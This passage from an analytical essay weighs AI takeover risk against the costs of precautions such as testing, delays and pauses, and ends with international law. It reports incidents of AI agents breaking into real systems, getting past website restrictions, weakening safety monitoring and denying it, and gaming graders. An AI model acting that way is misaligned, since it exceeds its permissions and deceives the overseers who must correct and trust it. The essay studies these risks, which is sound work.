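Researchers could test parts of this step, such as whether AI agents can keep a simulated power grid running without help, or whether a human team can recover a computer network from them. They could not test a contest for control of the whole world. Observing how much people come to depend on AI will also provide some evidence.

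### Which incidents are precursors

Experiments such as Højmark's test a step in the chain, whereas a precursor is an event outside an experimenter's design that completes part of it. Most of the incidents of 2026 have two plausible readings:

| Incident | Reason to call it a precursor | Reason to call it an ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into real organisations' systems | They did harm in pursuit of a narrow task | They had been told that everything was a simulation |
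| Claude models got past restrictions on websites | They gained access nobody had given them | The access served a single task and did little harm |
| OpenAI's agents weakened safety monitoring | They removed a check on themselves, and one denied it | They may have misread routine instructions |
| A Claude model sent police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic took two months to notice | The model seemed to be filling in a form with example text |

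One way to classify an incident is to ask whether the same cause would bring a more capable system closer to takeover. The cause of the false tip would not, since a better model would just write more convincing example text. The break-ins are harder to classify. A more capable model with the same mistaken belief could do much more damage, but it would have no reason to hold on to the systems after the exercise ended.

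SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes one break-in that looks even more like an ordinary fault. The model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the test setup prevented it. It then attacked a real computer that it took to be part of the test. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the other three.

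OpenAI's monitoring cases are the closest to precursors of a takeover. A more capable agent with the same tendency would remove stronger safeguards, and people would be less likely to find out. Reactor analysts have models of how likely an incident was to get worse, but nobody has one for incidents like these. Counting them can show which safeguards need repair, but it can't give us a rate of takeover.

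### Applying the threshold-likelihood test

Henry Shue's threshold likelihood requires that scientists understand the mechanism behind a harm well and that the conditions for the mechanism to operate are accumulating. AI takeover comes closer to meeting the second requirement than the first.

One argument that the mechanism is well understood is that its parts are ordinary and require no new laws of nature. Researchers have watched models learn the wrong aim, break promises to satisfy a grader, hide what they did and get around restrictions. Højmark and colleagues also explain why more training should make the problem worse. Pleasing the grader earns high scores in many kinds of training, so models become more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it. Their measurements of o3 fit that prediction. Advocates of this view can add that Molina and Rowland were right about the ozone layer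 even though they had missed the most important reactions.

Molina and Rowland could start from measured reaction rates, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what aims a given training method will produce. OpenAI couldn't explain what its own agents had done. The power-seeking theorems can give opposite results depending on how someone counts states, and experts disagree about whether a rational agent would even protect its goals. No experiments have tested the step from a contained incident to permanent global control. Ignorance about how training shapes aims is a reason to worry, but it doesn't meet Shue's test, which requires knowledge of a mechanism.

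The evidence that the conditions for takeover are accumulating is stronger. AI agents can complete longer tasks, companies are giving them more work, and AI is speeding up its own development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. That forecast goes far beyond what measurements of these trends can support on their own.

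Growth in AI capability is worth tracking, even though a sceptic can object that nearly everything people hope to get from AI requires capability, so its growth is not specifically a sign of takeover. Chemists were right to track CFCs in the air, which were harmless until they reached the ozone layer. The sceptic's stronger objection is that protections are accumulating too. OpenAI's researchers spent 77% more documented working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, and Anthropic says that many of the behaviours behind the break-ins have changed considerably in newer models. No agreed measure shows whether the protections are keeping up with the capabilities.

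The conditions for capable AI agents that sometimes evade their overseers are accumulating. Researchers understand fairly well how such evasion arises, but not how it would lead to a takeover, so AI takeover does not yet pass Shue's test if the test is applied strictly. Shue offered the test as one sufficient reason to act, however, so some precautions may still be worth taking.

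## What precaution against AI takeover costs and whether it can wait

People can often agree on a precaution against AI takeover while disagreeing about how likely takeover is. They only have to agree that the probability is above the break-even point, which is the precaution's cost divided by the part of the loss from takeover that it would prevent.

The following example uses invented costs and effects to compare a testing programme with a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Suppose a takeover would cost $1,000 trillion, about eight years of world output.

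| | Testing programme | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 billion | $5 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 10% |
| Break-even probability | 0.05% | 5% |
| Average loss prevented if the risk is 0.12% | $12 billion | $120 billion |
| Average loss prevented if the risk is 20% | $2 trillion | $20 trillion |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics gave a median probability of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group gave 20%. If we use those numbers for takeover, both groups should support the testing programme, but only the worried group should support the pause.

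This agreement about testing depends on how well testing works, which nobody knows. If the programme removed only 0.1% of the risk, its break-even probability would be 0.5%, so the sceptics should reject it. Even the worried group should reject the pause if it removed only 1% of the risk, because its break-even probability would then be 50%.

Someone who counts future generations might judge the loss from a takeover to be a hundred times larger, which would lower the break-even probability of the pause to 0.05%. But any chance that the pause itself leads to a takeover would then also count a hundred times as much.

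### Measures from cheap to expensive

Real measures don't come with a price, but we can put them in a rough order of cost:

| Measure | Main cost | Why it might do little |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk assessments | Staff, later releases | Models may recognise tests, and companies may report selectively |
| Incident reporting | Staff, bad publicity | Companies can report only what they notice |
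| Security against theft and escape | Engineers, slower research | It doesn't change a model's aims |
| Waiting before a new model may do AI research | Weeks or months of slower progress | Researchers keep using the previous model |
| Limits on open models | Lost access for researchers, small companies and the public | Closed models can also escape control |
| A pause | Delayed medicines and growth | Other developers may carry on |

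Cheap measures can start before anyone knows exactly how to design them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) accepts that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but thinks that waiting for mature research could take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough rules, notice what goes wrong and revise them. This is sensible for testing, where a bad rule wastes some money, but would be a poor way to run a pause, because a mistake could cost trillions.

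However, a low-cost measure can still be ineffective. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write the requirements so that an unwilling company couldn't game them. Most large developers already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests might change little unless a bad result had consequences.

Limits on open models, which anyone can download and run, are more contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor use them as an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* because the burden would fall unevenly. The people and companies that benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a speculative risk. But waiting for evidence is a particular problem with open models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

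### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently tried a measure from the middle of the range. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January.

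Anthropic's postponement of one training run seems to delay dangerous capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay, a median of 2 to 3 days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continued.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a 60-to-90-day wait, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould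 and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it is not an independent check on Lifland's estimates.

Even the longer wait, 126 days, is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

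Counting days may slightly understate the benefit of the six-week delay, because better security could lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. But outsiders can't easily check what happened. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining, and that it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing for investors. In that filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds that had to buy the stock may explain part of the rise. The delay seems to have cost little and had a small effect, so it is weak evidence of what a real pause would cost.

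### When waiting for evidence is wise

Waiting is wise when people can undo the harm, or when warnings come early enough for a remedy to work. If forecasters can give a town three days' notice of a flood, and filling sandbags takes one day, the town can wait for the forecast, but not if its only protection is a wall that takes two years to build. Waiting is also unwise when the first full-scale event can't be undone, unless clear warnings come before it.

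An AI takeover would, by definition, give AI lasting control, so waiting is safe only if clear warnings come first and people can respond in time. Governments respond slowly. Amodei describes political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the European Commission's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, entered into force only in August 2024.

A pause could also become riskier while people wait. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano worries that existing risk assessments would not reveal a loss of control until it was too late. He adds that a company that had already built a very powerful system might find it risky to hold back, because someone could steal the system or the methods used to build it.

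We can use the invented pause to estimate how much these problems matter. Suppose a 0.12% risk and a 20% risk are equally likely, and two years of research would show which is right. Pausing now prevents an average loss of about $10.1 trillion, for a net gain of $5.1 trillion. Waiting, and then pausing only if the research shows a 20% risk, gains $15 trillion half the time, or $7.5 trillion on average. Waiting is better if a pause will still work in two years. Pausing now is better if, in the 20% case, a later pause has more than about a one in three chance of coming too late.

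### Fast and slow progress

The main disagreement about waiting is therefore over how soon AI could become too capable to control. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If this forecast is right, a law that took as long as the EU's would come too late, and the evidence that persuaded sceptics might arrive only months before the danger.

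The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By then, governments could have revised their laws several times, and researchers could have tested many of the doubtful steps in the takeover argument.

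If a pause would come too late once such AI exists, then in the invented example waiting is better on Erdil's 20% and pausing now is better on Kokotajlo's figure. This comparison simplifies a lot. AI could surpass every expert and still do what people want, which would leave more time. But two years of research might not settle how large the risk is, and then waiting would achieve little.

There are reasonable arguments for both forecasts. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. METR, however, found that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Forecasts also change quickly. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the AI Futures Project had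 delayed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Ten months later, the group thought that something close to superintelligence might well arrive before 2028. A government that had based its policy on the 2034 forecast would have had to reverse it within a year.

Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This favours spending now on the ability to slow down. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop tools for pacing AI research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend similar "low-regret" preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This seems right under either forecast. In the invented example, waiting gains $2.4 trillion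 more than pausing at once, but only if people can still pause later, so it is worth spending a good deal to keep that option.

### The case against costly precaution

A pause delays the benefits of AI as well as the danger. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Nick Bostrom argues that more people would die because of this delay, since superintelligent AI might cure diseases and old age. Counting only people alive today, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

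About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year pause saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. A pause that cut the risk by a tenth would save lives on balance only if the initial risk were above about 7.5%.

The main weakness is the assumption that superintelligence would end death almost at once. If it took twenty years to develop and distribute the cures, many people would die in the meantime with or without a pause. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, the same pause would be worthwhile at a risk above 0.75%. The calculation also gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying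 it fully.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* gives another reply, that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. This is a good answer to worries about the economy but a weaker one to Bostrom, because existing systems may not be able to cure old age.

Some opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm and would be hard to restart. But investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps, and a pause with a clear condition for ending should frighten them less than an indefinite one.

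A second objection is that restrictions could make takeover more likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they probably would. Careful companies might obey while careless ones caught up, or computing power might build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. If the hypothetical pause added even 2 percentage points to the risk of takeover, its break-even probability would rise from 5% to 25%, and the worried group should oppose it too.

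A company that stops alone is especially likely to have this problem. A comment on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, supposes that fast development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then double the risk, from 20% to 40%. The arithmetic is correct, but every company can believe it is the safest. If they all reason this way, none will stop, which is an argument for rules that apply to all of them.

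The same problem arises between countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore also slow China somewhat. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates make a moderate slowdown look more feasible than its critics assume, but they don't justify a pause of several years without an agreement.

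Precaution could also concentrate power. Limits on open models would leave the best AI with a few companies, and enforcing a pause would give governments new powers to inspect and control computing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times criticized Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to gain "regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but companies often benefit from rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

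Supporters of a pause reply that governments already control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian, and that large data centres are hard to hide. This is persuasive while advanced AI needs such centres, but less so if better methods let people train it on ordinary computers. Supporters can add that the current race concentrates power, since two American companies lead the field. So the danger depends largely on the kind of precaution. Outside testing and incident reporting tell the public more about powerful companies, whereas licensing could protect those companies from competition.

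### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to act. Their argument can be put in four steps:

- Premise 1: The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it now covers any threat to humanity's existence.
- Premise 2: The human right to life obliges states to protect people against threats to their lives, including uncertain ones.
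- Premise 3: AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows the probability, but experts generally agree that it is above zero.
- Conclusion: States must regulate AI to reduce this risk.

The first premise is disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact content. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had become general international law, and in 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea saw only a "trend" in that direction. Most of the precedents concern the environment, so extending the principle to AI requires a further argument.

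The third premise sets the standard of evidence too low. If any chance above zero were enough to create a duty, almost any activity would create one. Manson's catastrophe principle has the same fault. The European court that upheld the ban on antibiotics in animal feed required more than a hypothetical risk. Druzin and colleagues could repair the premise by relying on experiments and incidents in which AI systems evaded control, but this evidence supports only the early steps towards a takeover.

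Enforcement would be difficult even if the argument succeeded. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, and Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A legal duty could still help campaigners and national courts pressure governments.

The conclusion also doesn't determine which regulations states must adopt. A government could claim to comply by requiring safety tests, while its critics insisted on a pause. The Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, so a court that applied it to AI would still have to compare each measure's cost with how much danger it removes.
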